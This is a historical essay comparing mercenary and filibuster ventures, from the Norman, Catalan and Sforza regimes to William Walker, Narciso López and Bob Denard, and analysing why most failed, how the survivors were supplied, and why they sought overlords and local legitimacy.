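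Colleoni's career is better evidence that a condottiere's reliability could depend on his terms of service. Between 1447 and 1450 he served the Ambrosian Republic, then Sforza, then Venice. But from 1455 until his death twenty years later he was Venice's captain-general, with estates and a large salary, and he left the republic much of his fortune.

This fits the work of Michael Mallett, a military historian of Renaissance Italy. In passages that Leeson and Piano quote, he writes that mercenaries "acknowledged no loyalties, even to their temporary employers", but also that Venice "domesticated" its captains with rewards, fiefs and citizenship. The first description suits the roving companies and short contracts of the fourteenth century better than the long service that Venice later arranged, though Machiavelli wrote as if the two were the same.

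William Caferro's *Italy and the companies of adventure in the fourteenth century* (1996) ranks the companies with plague and famine among the worst scourges of the age, so Machiavelli did not invent the damage they did. But Caferro's *Toward an Understanding of Florentine Infantry in the Age of the Companies* (2022) finds that Florence's infantry included skilled professionals whom officials chose with care. One of the city's captains, Nerio da Montegarullo, died in 1362 defending a small town for Florence. Mercenaries often stole from civilians and often served competently, and some probably did both.

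Machiavelli also had a project to defend, the citizen militia he had organised for Florence. Spanish troops defeated it in 1512, and he lost his job as a result. When he later wrote a dialogue in favour of citizen armies, he gave his own views to the condottiere Fabrizio Colonna. *Machiavelli's Art of War*, a modern reassessment of that dialogue, notes that Mallett credits Colonna more than any other captain with Spain's military success in Italy.

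Machiavelli's remedy for doubtful captains was to kill them. Engelsberg Ideas' *Machiavelli's take on mercenaries* describes Florence's execution of its general Paolo Vitelli in 1499, without any evidence of guilt, and Cesare Borgia's murder of his rebellious captains at Sinigaglia three years later. Such killings removed individual captains, but a reputation for them must have made others warier of entering an employer's city. Venice had killed Carmagnola and still kept Colleoni for twenty years, because it could offer him a secure income and a place in its society. The Ambrosian Republic could offer Sforza neither. It had little money, its government changed every few months, and it existed to prevent what he wanted most, which was to rule Milan himself.

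## Failed expeditions and how rare success was

William Walker, James Brooke and Francesco Sforza are known mainly because they took power. Their careers can show how a band of outsiders might succeed, but not how often such bands did, since others may have done much the same things and lost. The same bias made the figure of one in five look like a success rate for condottieri.

Famous successes misled the adventurers of the 1850s. *The Last Years of Manifest Destiny* (Stout, 1971) describes men who looked at north-western Mexico and thought of Cortés, of Sam Houston, who had won Texas with fewer than a thousand men, and of John Charles Frémont, who had conquered California with fewer still. They seem to have learned less from failures. Henry Crabb marched into Sonora in 1857, three years after Mexican soldiers had shot the leader of the previous expedition there.

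### What a count would need

Nobody seems to have published a full count of private expeditions of this kind. The best place to start is probably May's *Manifest Destiny's Underworld*, which covers American filibustering from the 1820s to the 1860s, including minor expeditions. But it deals with only one country over a few decades, and calculating a success rate would also require rules about what to count.

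Any count of attempts needs a rule for when an attempt begins. American authorities blocked Walker's planned 1859 expedition on the steamship *Philadelphia*. *Washington Immolating Spartacus*, a chapter in a biography of Walker, also describes the Knights of the Golden Circle, a secret society that wanted to conquer Mexico for slavery. Between 300 and 900 members were in the Rio Grande valley in the spring of 1860, but they soon went home without invading. Some plots may never have existed. Jacobin's *The Guns That Nobody Hired* (2026) begins its survey with Aaron Burr, the former US vice president who allegedly conspired to found his own country.

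Counting successes also requires a rule for who is an outsider. In *By-Ways of War* (1901), Roche thought that filibusters rarely succeeded and named Cortés and Houston among the few who had. But many of the Texan rebels already lived in Texas, so Houston's war was at least partly a settlers' revolt.

A rough tally for the 1850s gives one success in twelve attempts, or about 8%. Stout lists six leaders who made major attempts on Sonora and Baja California between 1848 and 1862. All six failed, one of them twice, for a total of seven failures. Narciso López landed twice in Cuba and Walker three times in Central America. Only Walker's landing of 1855 led to control of a government, and he lost the country within two years. Counting ventures that never got started would lower the rate further. The rate does not apply to eleventh-century Italy, where conditions were much easier for the Normans.

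### Narciso López in Cuba

López was a Venezuelan-born general who had served Spain and lived for years in Cuba, then a Spanish colony. He fled to the United States after a conspiracy failed in 1848. According to the Historic New Orleans Collection, federal authorities stopped his first invasion plan, in New York, and he moved to New Orleans, where he found money, recruits and a friendly press.

In May 1850 López landed 521 men at Cárdenas, a port about ninety miles from Havana. According to *The Lopez Expeditions to Cuba 1848-1851* (Caldwell, 1915), his men were to take the railway to Matanzas within a day and send a party to blow up a bridge near Havana. Meanwhile, enough Cubans would enlist to make an army of 5,000, which López expected to grow to 30,000.

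The governor and his small garrison surrendered by eight in the morning, but the Cubans did not enlist. The townspeople treated the Americans politely and handed over old weapons they did not intend to use themselves. About twenty Spanish soldiers seem to have changed sides, though Spanish accounts deny it. López heard that 3,000 troops were coming and ordered his men back to the ship that afternoon. He wanted to land again farther west, but the ship ran aground on the way out, the men threw the spare arms overboard to refloat it, and only fifteen voted to go with him. A Spanish warship chased them into Key West.

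In July 1851 two small groups of Cubans rebelled, one near Puerto Príncipe and the other at Trinidad. Spanish troops quickly crushed both, but people in New Orleans heard that the rebels were winning and dismissed reports of their defeat as Spanish inventions. López sailed in August with just over 400 men. At Key West he heard that three towns had risen, so he dropped a planned detour to collect his artillery and went straight to the coast west of Havana. On the morning he came ashore, 750 Spanish soldiers were already aboard a steamer to go after him.

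López marched inland and left about 120 men with the baggage under William Crittenden, a nephew of the US attorney general. The main column beat about 400 Spaniards at Las Pozas, but most of Crittenden's men never rejoined it. About fifty of them put to sea in four boats. A Spanish ship caught them, and the captain general had them shot in Havana on 16 August. Crittenden wrote in a last letter that he had "not met a single patriot" in Cuba.

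Only two locals joined López during the campaign. Rain ruined his cartridges, and his men marched barefoot and ate his horse. By 24 August he had about 140 men and 69 guns, most of them useless. Spanish cavalry scattered the column that day, and the Spanish garrotted him in Havana about a week later.

Both expeditions failed after landing, when the expected Cuban support did not come. López had some reason to expect it. In July 1851 the captain general, José de la Concha, told Madrid that the desire for annexation or independence already amounted to fanaticism. Caldwell thinks that success would have won López supporters, but that the crushing of the July risings and the shooting of Crittenden's men frightened people off. He adds that a foreign army was a poor way to start a revolt. López needed discontented Cubans to join him before he could win, but they could safely wait to see which side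 was winning.

### Raousset-Boulbon in Sonora

Count Gaston de Raousset-Boulbon had spent two inheritances in France before he went to California for gold. Unlike López, he had an invitation. In April 1852 he signed a contract with Jecker, Torre and Company, a Mexican banking house, to bring 150 Frenchmen to reopen abandoned mines in northern Sonora. The company would pay for the expedition and take half of what they found. The president of Mexico supported the plan, and many Mexicans hoped the settlers would help keep out Apache raiders. Stout says Raousset-Boulbon recruited nearly 200 men, while an 1863 report in The Spectator put the number at 250.

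By the time Count Raousset-Boulbon landed, a rival bank had turned Sonora's officials against him. General Miguel Blanco, the state's military commander, repeatedly summoned him to headquarters, but he never went. Blanco then told the French to give up their citizenship and urged them to cut the party to fifty unarmed men, which the count thought suicidal in Apache country. According to *Raousset-Boulbon, Gaston Raul de (1817–1854)*, an encyclopedia entry, his own company cut off his supplies. He tried to start a revolt for Sonoran independence, but Manuel María Gándara, the local politician he most needed, would not join.

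In October the French stormed Hermosillo, a town of about 15,000 people, in two hours. Eighteen of them died, including three of the count's best officers. Dysentery then disabled the count and several others. His men carried him towards the coast on a litter, and on 4 November they surrendered. American newspapers speculated that Blanco had bought them off for about $11,000.

Stout blames the failure largely on the count's health, which seems too generous. The illness probably affected the timing of the failure more than the outcome, because even a healthy commander would have been holding a hostile town with a couple of hundred men, no supplier and no Mexican allies.

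The Mexican government unintentionally arranged passage for most of Raousset-Boulbon's army on his second expedition. He spent months in Mexico City in 1853 negotiating with the dictator, Antonio López de Santa Anna, then broke off the talks and returned to San Francisco to recruit. To leave him fewer recruits, Santa Anna told the Mexican consul there to hire Frenchmen as settlers, in groups of no more than fifty. Instead the consul put about 480 men, most of them French, on one ship, the *Challenge*, and Raousset-Boulbon's lieutenants went with them.

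General John Wool, the US commander on the Pacific coast, also wanted to stop the count. He delayed the *Challenge* under an old law on passenger numbers, but the ship still sailed. He had the Mexican consul arrested for breaking American neutrality, although the consul was working for Mexico.

At Guaymas the Mexican commander, José María Yáñez, gave old muskets to only 125 of the newcomers, with ten bullets each. Raousset-Boulbon followed in a small boat with 180 rifles and entered the town in disguise. He attacked the barracks on 13 July 1854, after the Mexicans had obtained a copy of his battle plan. More than half of his men ran to the American consul's house, and forty-eight died. A firing squad shot Raousset-Boulbon on 12 August, or on the 13th according to the Online Archive of California.

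The first expedition broke down when his hosts withdrew their consent and he could find no other Mexicans to replace them. The second was defeated in battle. Its men were badly armed, and many had signed on as settlers.

### Henry Crabb at Caborca

Crabb was a former California state senator who had married into the Ainsas, a prominent Sonoran family. According to Lindsay (1973), Crabb supposedly made a bargain in 1856 with Ignacio Pesqueira, who was fighting Gándara for control of Sonora. Crabb would bring soldiers, and Pesqueira would give him land. But Pesqueira won without him, denied making any deal, and called on Sonorans to arm themselves against the invaders.

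Crabb set out in January 1857 with nearly a hundred men. An associate, John Cosby, was to bring another 900 by sea but never recruited them. Crabb reached Caborca on 1 April with about seventy men, having let his ammunition wagons fall miles behind. He drove off the first attackers, who took refuge in the church, but then occupied a house opposite, where Mexican reinforcements surrounded him. According to the *San Diego Herald*, a newspaper openly sympathetic to filibusters, a burning arrow set fire to the roof of the house.

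Crabb surrendered on 6 April, and the Mexicans shot him and the other survivors the next morning. Bockelman, in *Henry A. Crabb and 57 of his followers are executed*, counts fifty-eight dead in all, while *Crabb, Henry A. (1827–1857)* gives sixty. The Mexicans spared a sixteen-year-old boy. They also shot the sixteen men who were bringing up the ammunition.

The expedition had broken down before it crossed the border. Pesqueira had already won his war, so an armed American who said he had been promised land could only embarrass him. Walker's Nicaraguan employers had to put up with Walker because they were still losing their war when he arrived.

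### Bob Denard in the Comoros

Bob Denard, a French mercenary who had fought in the Congo, Yemen and Biafra, came closest to a modern success. In January 1977 he flew into Cotonou with fewer than a hundred men to overthrow the government of Benin, but failed and left within hours. The following year he tried again in the Comoros, islands between Mozambique and Madagascar that had declared independence from France in 1975. Denard knew the country because he had helped its president, Ali Soilih, consolidate power after a coup.

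On 13 May 1978 Denard came ashore at night with about fifty men from a converted trawler and overthrew Soilih, who died in custody two weeks later. Soilih's young militiamen had made his government widely hated, and crowds welcomed the mercenaries. Denard restored Ahmed Abdallah, whom he had helped Soilih defeat in 1975, to the presidency. Denard himself controlled the Presidential Guard, several hundred Comorians under a few dozen European officers. He converted to Islam, married locally and went into business.

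The guard could have beaten any other force in the islands, but a poor country could not easily pay for it. South Africa paid for it for most of the 1980s, in return for a discreet base for evading sanctions and eavesdropping on its neighbours. France kept up its aid to Abdallah and left Denard alone. In practice, two governments backed Denard, though neither did so openly.

In November 1989 someone shot Abdallah dead in his palace while Denard was in the room. A French court later acquitted Denard of murder. South Africa, by then trying to improve its foreign relations, stopped paying. France sent forces to the islands, and on 15 December Denard left without a fight, after eleven and a half years. He came back in September 1995 with about thirty men in inflatable boats and overthrew another president. This time French troops landed within a week and took him prisoner.

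### The plots of 2004 and 2020

In March 2004 police in Zimbabwe arrested Simon Mann, a former British army officer, and nearly seventy men whose aircraft had stopped in Harare to collect weapons. They were on their way to Equatorial Guinea, a small oil producer in West Africa, to replace its president with an exiled opponent. The authorities there arrested an advance party that had already arrived. South African intelligence had learned of the plan and warned the governments concerned.

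In May 2020 about sixty men, mostly Venezuelan deserters and exiles, tried to reach Venezuela by boat from Colombia and capture President Nicolás Maduro. Jordan Goudreau, a former American special forces soldier, had organised them, and two other American veterans went along. Colombian police had seized some of their weapons in March, and the Associated Press described the plot two days before the first boat arrived. No one rose to support the expedition, and Venezuelan forces killed several of the men and captured most of the others.

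### Sorting the causes

| Cause | Clearest cases | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| No local rising | López, Raousset-Boulbon in 1852, Crabb, Venezuela | why people did not join |
| Supplies cut | Raousset-Boulbon in 1852, Walker from December 1856 | whether full supplies would have been enough |
| Desertion and disease | Raousset-Boulbon in 1852, Walker at Rivas | whether a healthy, loyal force would have won |
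| Neighbours uniting | Walker | whether a less threatening ruler would have escaped it |
| Interception by governments | López in New York, Walker in 1857 and 1859, Equatorial Guinea | how many others gave up for fear of it |

The lack of local recruits is the easiest cause of failure to document, because witnesses on both sides noticed it. The reasons for it are mostly inferred, since the people of Cárdenas left little evidence of whether they liked Spanish rule, feared Spanish soldiers or distrusted Americans.

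Interception is harder to assess, because an effective law leaves few expeditions to study. The home state also did not always do the intercepting. The United States policed French adventurers in San Francisco, and Zimbabwe stopped Mann. Lindsay thinks Crabb's death discouraged further filibustering, but she also partly credits the Civil War, and the two came too close together to separate their effects.

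These dangers also come in a rough order, since a band has to get away from port, land, find partners and win before its neighbours have much reason to unite against it. Hostile neighbours look like a rare cause of failure, but that may be because most expeditions ended too soon to meet them. Roussel de Bailleul, the Norman who seized towns in Anatolia, lasted long enough for his enemies to hire an army against him.

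### Thomson's argument and Denard

Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* also explains why governments stopped accepting private violence abroad. It had cost rulers little, and they could deny responsibility for it. But their subjects also attacked the wrong people and dragged their rulers into quarrels. Other governments stopped accepting the denials, and a state that claimed sole authority over its people struggled to explain why it could not control them. In Thomson's account, states came to suppress private violence to manage these problems with one another, not because they disapproved of violence.

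Spain responded to López's first landing with a warning, quoted by Caldwell, that it would appeal to the rest of Europe if American citizens could freely make war on a country with which their government was at peace. *The Times* of London complained that the American states shared a common defence but left each one free to attack a friendly power. President Zachary Taylor's administration confiscated López's ship and prosecuted his associates, but it won no convictions because public opinion in the South so strongly favoured the filibusters.

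Denard is a harder case for Thomson's argument to explain. France could control its citizens abroad in 1978, as it showed by removing him within weeks in 1989 and within days in 1995, but it chose not to remove him for eleven years. France had no specific law against mercenary work until 2003. In 2006 a Paris court convicted him over the 1995 coup, gave him a suspended sentence, and found that French intelligence had known of his plans.

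This weakens any claim that states now routinely suppress private conquest, but it does less damage to Thomson's explanation. France never admitted to backing Denard, which suggests that open support would have caused it trouble, and it acted when a president's death made him an embarrassment. Deniable violence had survived only while a government able to end it found it useful. Walker could at least hope that a friendly jury would protect him from his own government, whereas Denard depended on Paris continuing to tolerate him.

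## Where men, money and ships came from without a sponsor

No home government paid for the five main regimes when they took power, so each had to find its own income, ships and replacements for dead soldiers. Bob Denard lost the Comoros within weeks of when South Africa decided to stop paying for his guard.

| Regime | Band at entry | Who invited it | New recruits | Main income | Who could cut the supply | Years in power |
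|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 56–58 men | Nicaragua's Democrats | steamer passengers from the United States | shipowners' loans and credit, seized property | the shipowners, or an army on the San Juan River | about 1.5 |
| Brookes | one schooner's crew | a prince of Brunei | Malays and Ibans, with officers from Britain | antimony, opium and other monopolies | the Royal Navy, the Malay chiefs | 105 |
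| Normans | unknown (500–700 knights by 1041) | Lombard nobles | migrants from northern France, some locals | wages, then tribute and land | no single power | 164 |
| Catalan Company | about 6,500 in 1303, perhaps 3,300 in 1311 | the Byzantine emperor, then the duke of Athens | men from Aragonese lands and Sicily, Turks until 1311 | wages, then plunder, then land | the kings of Sicily | 77 |
| Sforza | an established mercenary army | the Ambrosian Republic | Italian professional soldiers | contract pay, town taxes, Medici loans | whoever was paying him | 49 |

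The Catalan figure for 1303 is Muntaner's total, but the Byzantine historian Gregoras gave a much lower one. Medieval History Library repeats Muntaner's total and adds that the men sailed in thirty-six ships. The figure for 1311 includes the Company's Turkish cavalry.

### Newcomers and subjects

Most of these countries have no good population counts, so the ratios of adventurers to subjects are rough. Nicaragua had roughly a quarter of a million people in the 1850s, so Walker's army, which peaked at about 1,200, had about one soldier for every 200 people. The few Europeans in Sarawak in 1857 lived among some 4,000 Chinese and many more Malays and Dayaks, and the state had about half a million people by the dynasty's last years. If southern Italy had only a million people in 1053, which is probably an underestimate, there was one horseman at Civitate for about every 330 people, based on a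 force of 3,000.

The inventory of Antic Sabater, the notary who died at Thebes, allows a very crude estimate of the ratio of country people to Company members in the duchy of Athens. He owned fifteen peasant holdings. If all 1,500 of the Company's fighting men had owned as many, there would have been 22,500 holdings, with about 100,000 people on them. Sabater was probably richer than most, so there may have been fewer than thirty country people for each of the Company's 3,000 members, counting women and children. The ratio means little for Sforza, since his soldiers and his subjects were both Italian.

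These ratios do not match how long the regimes lasted. The Brookes had the fewest newcomers per subject and stayed for 105 years, while the Catalans probably had the most and were short of soldiers throughout. Who did the fighting seems to have mattered more, and in Sarawak most fighters were subjects.

### Links to home

None of these bands was fully cut off from a home society, though the Catalans came close for a time. Steamers brought Walker recruits from the United States. The shipowner Garrison advanced the fares of most of the early recruits from California, and even Vanderbilt carried some unintentionally. When Walker's government revoked the Transit Company's charter in February 1856, it held back the news until a party of travellers had crossed the lake. A company steamer then left New Orleans with more than 250 recruits, whose fares one of Walker's agents had paid with drafts on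 Vanderbilt. By Walker's count, over 1,200 Americans able to bear arms were in Nicaragua on 1 March.

Brooke got warships from Britain, but hardly any soldiers. The navy had its own reasons for helping him, including the prize money The Gazette mentions. Kaur (1995), in *The Babbling Brookes*, an economic history of Sarawak, adds that he secured its help by opening Kuching as a free port. Britain was already interested in the coast, which lay on the trade route to China and was thought to have plenty of coal for steamships. Brooke benefited from this existing policy but could not control it.

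The Normans had no navy or shipping line behind them, but men kept coming. *Map of Italy* (2023) recounts the legend of Salerno, in which the Normans who drove off the besiegers declined to stay but promised to take the prince's gifts home and tell people about paid military work in Italy. The story is unreliable, but this kind of recruiting needed no organisation, because seeing a man come home rich was enough to attract others.

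Catalan merchants were in the Byzantine empire before the Company arrived. According to Medieval History Library, James I of Aragon let the merchants of Barcelona appoint consuls there as early as 1268, and Andronikos II gave Spanish traders special privileges in about 1290. After 1312 the Company's ties to Sicily also brought it nobles and reinforcements. Sforza needed no such overseas link because he could hire soldiers in nearby towns.

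The Catalan Company at Gallipoli between 1305 and 1307 is the hardest case for this argument. Its employer had tried to destroy it, and most of its men were gone. Yet merchants still came to trade, and Berenguer d'Entença brought 500 more men from the west. The Turks who joined made up most of its numbers, so it could perhaps have lasted a few years without Catalonia. But it did not gain a country then, and it had to leave once it had stripped the land.

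### Importing soldiers, recruiting locally and raising heirs

A regime can replace its losses by importing men from home, by recruiting among its subjects and neighbours, or by having its men settle and raise heirs who take over their land and duties. Imported soldiers need transport and a reason to come, while local recruits are nearby but may have aims of their own. Heirs take almost twenty years to grow up.

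Walker relied almost entirely on what he could bring in from abroad. He offered land to families, and if Gobat's figure of 12,000 colonists, which the University of Pittsburgh repeats, is roughly right, many people came to stay. But he surrendered eighteen months after taking Granada, too soon for children born to settlers under his rule to grow up.

Brooke relied on local fighters before he had any title. Kaur describes the later system as one in which Malays handled politics, Chinese traded and Ibans fought. The government did not trust its soldiers to move about freely, and Ibans needed a pass to travel outside their districts. Sarawak never had a large class of European settlers, so a century later the Brookes were still bringing in senior officials from Britain. Only the ruling family relied on heirs, first a nephew and then his son.

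The Normans began with men from abroad and took much longer to draw on local resources. They accepted local outlaws early on, but the siege of Bari, where they used Calabrian ships, came about fifty years after their first campaigns. Guiscard's son inherited the duchy in 1085, fifty-five years after the grant of Aversa, and Roger II was crowned a century after the grant. The Norman kings also had Greek and Muslim soldiers.

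That partnership did not last. Loud (2016), in *Communities, Cultures and Conflict in Southern Italy*, notes that it suited the Normans to tolerate Greek Christians and Muslims at first, but that both communities weakened over the next two centuries and finally disappeared. Latin Christians moved to Sicily from the mainland and northern Italy, much nearer than Normandy, and came to outnumber them.

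The Catalan Company tried all three methods within a decade, mostly out of necessity. It sailed with men from the west in 1303 and took in Turks at Gallipoli within four years. When the Turks refused to settle in 1311, it turned to raising heirs. A Catalan's son by a Greek wife could inherit his father's status and land, which made the shortage of Catholic women less of an obstacle. But the Company's laws kept most Greeks from joining the class of armed landowners. When the king of Sicily allowed two Greeks to marry Latin women in 1362, fifty years after the conquest, he still described the permission as an exception.

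By about 1380 conquerors and locals had become somewhat harder to tell apart. Medieval History Library lists a half-Greek, half-Catalan lord among the leading men, and another lord who employed 1,500 Albanian horsemen. The whole Company had that many western fighting men in 1311. If the figure is right, the Catalans had returned to hiring outsiders on a large scale, but only when they were losing the duchies.

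Francesco Sforza hired soldiers in the same market before and after he became duke of Milan. He ruled for sixteen years, and his son succeeded him.

### Does dependence on one supplier predict collapse?

Walker's supply routes to the United States were certainly a weakness. In a biographical essay quoted by House Divided, the historian Joseph Stout argued that cutting them made Walker's defeat easy, though "easy" is too strong given the coalition's losses. Walker had recruits in three American ports and ships on two oceans, but the recruits depended on the same two shipowners and the same narrow crossing.

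After Costa Rica took the San Juan River in December 1856, about 110 men still reached Walker from California in February and March. Then, while he was under siege, Morgan refused to keep running the San Francisco steamers with Garrison, and both men stopped supporting Walker. He had quarrelled with Vanderbilt to win them as partners.

In the 1840s Brooke probably needed the Royal Navy about as badly as Walker needed steamers, yet his dynasty lasted a century. Kaur lists naval support among the main reasons he survived, along with the support of the Malay elite and the Iban warriors.

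Walker and Brooke depended on their suppliers for different things. Walker was losing about ninety men a month and needed constant replacements. The navy gave Brooke a few large victories, and the raiding fleet it destroyed in 1849 was still gone in 1850. He also had several years to build his Iban forces before British support became less certain. When the miners took Kuching in 1857, he could call on Ibans, Malays and a commercial steamer.

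Brooke's case therefore counts against the claim that dependence on one supplier leads to collapse, but it fits the narrower claim that a regime is in danger if its supplier stops before the regime has found a substitute. Sforza's case fits too, since he carried on with his towns' revenues and Medici money when Venice stopped paying him in 1449. The Catalans had no substitute when Sicily fell into disorder after 1377, and they lost Thebes in 1379. The last rajah had none in 1941, when the forces Britain had provided could not stop the Japanese.

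But the narrower claim is too easy to defend, because a historian can decide afterwards whether a substitute was good enough. Walker, the later Catalans and the last rajah also faced invading armies, any of which might have won even against a well-supplied enemy. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of supply and invasion, particularly when all five were chosen because they took power. A fair test would include many more regimes and measure how much of each one's men and money came from its largest supplier, at a fixed date before the outcome was known. Adding the failed expeditions would not help much, since most of them ended before they needed resupply.

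### Why plunderers settle down

Plunder can pay for soldiers, but it ruins the people who produce what the soldiers take. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson used this problem to explain how bandits become governments. He got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but defeated a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits.

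In Olson's explanation, several bandits first rob the same area. None gains by leaving anything behind, since another will take it, so people stop producing and little is left to steal. If one bandit drives out the others and takes only a regular share, people keep the rest and have a reason to work. The bandit then gets more than he could by plunder.

This stationary bandit raises taxes until a higher rate would shrink production so much that he would collect less. He also has a reason to pay for public goods, above all peace. If his best tax rate is one-third, he gets a third of any increase in the country's income, so he gains from spending another coin on public goods as long as it adds more than three coins to that income.

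The bargain depends on how long he expects to stay. Suppose a vineyard is worth *V*, produces *y* a year and pays tax at rate *t*. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last *T* years does better to tax it than to seize and sell it only if

*t* × *y* × *T* > *V*.

For a vineyard worth ten years of its output and taxed at one-third, *T* has to be more than thirty years. A ruler who expects to be gone next year will take the vineyard, debase the coinage and refuse to pay his debts. In Olson's terms, he has become a roving bandit again, even if he is still king. A ruler who cares about his heirs has a longer horizon, which is one reason Olson thought subjects could benefit from dynasties.

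The Catalans at Gallipoli fit Olson's description of roving bandits well, since they stripped the country around them within about two years and had to leave. In Athens they behaved more like his stationary bandits, collecting regular dues from their peasants and trying to keep them from leaving. In 1365 their governor complained that a Venetian official in Euboea had freed many peasants who had fled there. Their edicts also seem to have kept harvests inside the duchies, until a treaty in 1331 let farmers from Euboea take home grain they had grown in the duchies under contract, after paying the usual tax.

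The model is less good at explaining why the change came in 1311. The Company already understood the value of taxing and had asked Walter of Brienne for land. It got a duchy only because he refused and died fighting it. Until then, it had not found a country without a strong army to defend it. After settling, its members went on raiding their neighbours and selling captives, and Thebes became their main slave market. This is consistent with Olson, whose ruler has no reason to protect people he does not tax, but it made enemies of the surrounding states.

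The Catalan Company also limited who could buy land, even when a Greek buyer might have farmed it better or paid more. It gave up income to keep estates in the hands of men who would fight. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) criticises Olson for assuming that stationary bandits behave like profit-maximisers, and cites Stalin and Mao as rulers who did not. The Catalans are a much milder exception. Their land rule may have been sensible for a small garrison, but a model of tax revenue leaves out such choices about security.

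The Brookes also fit Olson's theory poorly. They had a long horizon and, at least after 1868, a settled succession, so by his theory they should have invested heavily in the country. They did bring more peace. But Kaur finds that they undertook few development projects and left much of the building of roads, schools and other services to foreign businesses and missionaries, because they thought rapid change would harm their subjects. They also taxed some people much more lightly than others. In the 1850s James Brooke raised the opium tax on the Chinese gold miners, which by Kaur's account led to the rising of 1857 and the collapse of their industry. The Borneo Company, which later took over the gold mines, paid no royalty on gold until the mid-1890s, and then only 5%.

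## Why these rulers sought distant overlords and local titles

In Olson's theory, a ruler looks after a country better if he expects to keep it. At first, none of the five regimes could be sure of keeping what they had taken by force, because someone else could take it the same way. All five therefore asked a higher or foreign authority to confirm what they already held. They also tried, with very uneven success, to make their rule look lawful to the people they governed.

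| Regime | Outside confirmation | Claim to rule inside the country | What became of the outside tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normans | the pope, from 1059 | marriage into Salerno's ruling family, local law and officials | popes remained overlords after the dynasty ended |
| Catalan Company | the king of Sicily, from 1312 | marriage to Frankish lords' widows | the king's son took charge from 1317 |
| Brookes | the sultan of Brunei, from 1841–42; Britain, vaguely, from 1863 | restored Malay chiefs, Malay law | Sarawak took much of Brunei, then became a British colony |
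| Sforza | none until 1494 | marriage to the last duke's daughter, election, agreements with towns | a purchased grant did not stop the French |
| Walker | the United States, May 1856 | a Nicaraguan president, until June 1856 | Washington never recognised Walker's own presidency |

### What an overlord could supply

The most obvious gain from having an overlord was a lawful title, which a ruler could show to strangers and leave to his heirs. Such a title mattered a great deal among men who had started as equals, like the Norman counts who divided Apulia. An overlord could also deter rivals, since anyone who attacked his vassal risked a quarrel with him. Sometimes he sent troops, as the kings of Sicily did for the Catalans while they were able to.

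A distant overlord could also act as a judge. Members of a band rarely accept one another's rulings, and the Catalan Company had settled its worst disputes by murder and deposition before it had a duke. Later, its council could appeal to the king against a governor. More generally, Gibson (2008) argues in *From Stranger King to Stranger Shaikh* that any ordered society requires institutions that stand above everyday factions, whether divine kings, sacred laws or bureaucracies.

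### How much tribute is worth paying?

A small model illustrates why a ruler might give up a lot for this kind of protection. The numbers are invented. Suppose rule is worth *V* a year, and the yearly chance of overthrow is *p* without an overlord and *q* with one. The ruler then expects to last 1/*p* years or 1/*q* years. If the overlord takes a yearly tribute *t*, submission pays when

(*V* − *t*)/*q* > *V*/*p*, or *t* < *V*(1 − *q*/*p*).

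With *p* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.05, he can expect to rule for four years alone or twenty under an overlord. He should be willing to give up to 80% of *V* for an overlord, because twenty years on a fifth of the income are worth the same as four years on all of it.

Distance affects *q* because an overlord who can protect a ruler may also be able to remove him. A distant king might leave a 4% yearly risk from rivals and add a 1% risk of his own, which gives the 5% above. A king next door might cut the risk from rivals to 1% but add a 9% risk of taking the country himself. The total would then be 10%, and the most the ruler should pay would fall to 60% of *V*. The nearer king can also raise the tribute more easily later.

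The model does not discount future income. A ruler who discounts it at 10% a year should pay at most 57% in the first example, not 80%. The model also omits the risks that taxing subjects to pay the tribute will provoke a revolt and that the overlord will never send the help he promised. Recognised rulers might last longer than others even if recognition did nothing for them, because overlords prefer to recognise men who are already hard to remove, as Pope Nicholas II did with Robert Guiscard.

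The known tributes were far below 80%. The $1,000 a year that Brooke first promised the sultan would have been less than 1% of Sarawak's revenue in 1870. The overlords had little bargaining power, since they were mostly granting land they could not have taken back.

Some of the overlords these men preferred were nearby rather than distant. The pope's lands bordered Norman Capua, and Brunei was up the coast from Kuching. The pope and the sultan both had high rank but no army capable of governing these territories. The king of Sicily was farther from Athens, but he could send a son with soldiers and did so within five years.

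### What the overlords gained

Those who made the grants also benefited. The popes claimed southern Italy under the Donation of Constantine, a forged document in which the first Christian emperor gave them much of the West. As Gibbon points out, when the Normans accepted the land from a pope, each side confirmed the other's right to it. Frederick of Sicily got a duchy for a younger son without conquering it, and Brunei got an end to a rebellion.

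Historians used to describe papal overlordship mainly as a tool of papal ambition. In *Papal Overlordship and European Princes, 1000-1270* (2022), the historian Benedict Wiedemann concludes that kings and their subjects got more out of it than popes did. One of his cases is Melgueil, a county in southern France whose bishops used their tie to the papacy against local opponents. According to Wayno's 2023 review, *Wiedemann, Papal Overlordship & European Princes*, the book treats the homages of the twelfth-century Norman kings as rituals that neighbouring powers used when they needed them, not as signs of a permanent legal bond. If that is right, the model's fixed yearly bargain is too simple for the Normans, who renegotiated as they went along.

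*Super gentes et regna*, Wiedemann's (2018) article on papal authority over kings, quotes several oaths in which these rulers promised loyalty to those later popes who confirmed their investiture. A new pope therefore had to renew the grant if he wanted the same promise.

Rulers later grew wary of investiture. Popes had fought for decades to stop laymen from investing bishops. Wayno explains that after the dispute was settled in 1122, kings realised that being invested by a pope could give him a claim on their realm. Wiedemann finds that investiture had lost its importance in Norman Sicily by 1156, and the Sicilian kings' oaths of 1188 and 1192 do not mention it. The kings' caution was reasonable, because thirteenth-century popes considered deposing rulers and confiscating kingdoms under their protection.

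Other overlords turned a grant into control much sooner, as Cortés and the Catalan Company both found.

An overlord could also lose interest. On a voyage of 1409–11 the Chinese admiral Zheng He recognised Melaka, a Malay state, as the official port for western ships trading with China. The Ming emperors gave up on maritime trade in 1435. The following year Melaka's ruler converted definitively to Islam, and many other port rulers followed. Gibson argues that Islam raised Southeast Asian kings further above their subjects but also brought in scholars and holy men whose authority the kings never fully controlled. Indian sultans had likewise lost a source of symbolic legitimacy when the Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258 and ended the caliphate. They turned to Sufi shaykhs, Muslim mystics who claimed divine authority of their own.

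### Becoming lawful to the ruled

The newcomers also needed a claim to rule that their subjects would accept, because papal backing could not make Calabrian townspeople pay their taxes. The quickest way to get such a claim was marriage. Guiscard and Sforza married into the families they were replacing, and the sons of those marriages inherited. Some of the Catalans married the widows of the lords they had killed, but those lords had been foreigners too, so the marriages gave the Catalans estates without connecting them to the Greeks, who were most of the population.

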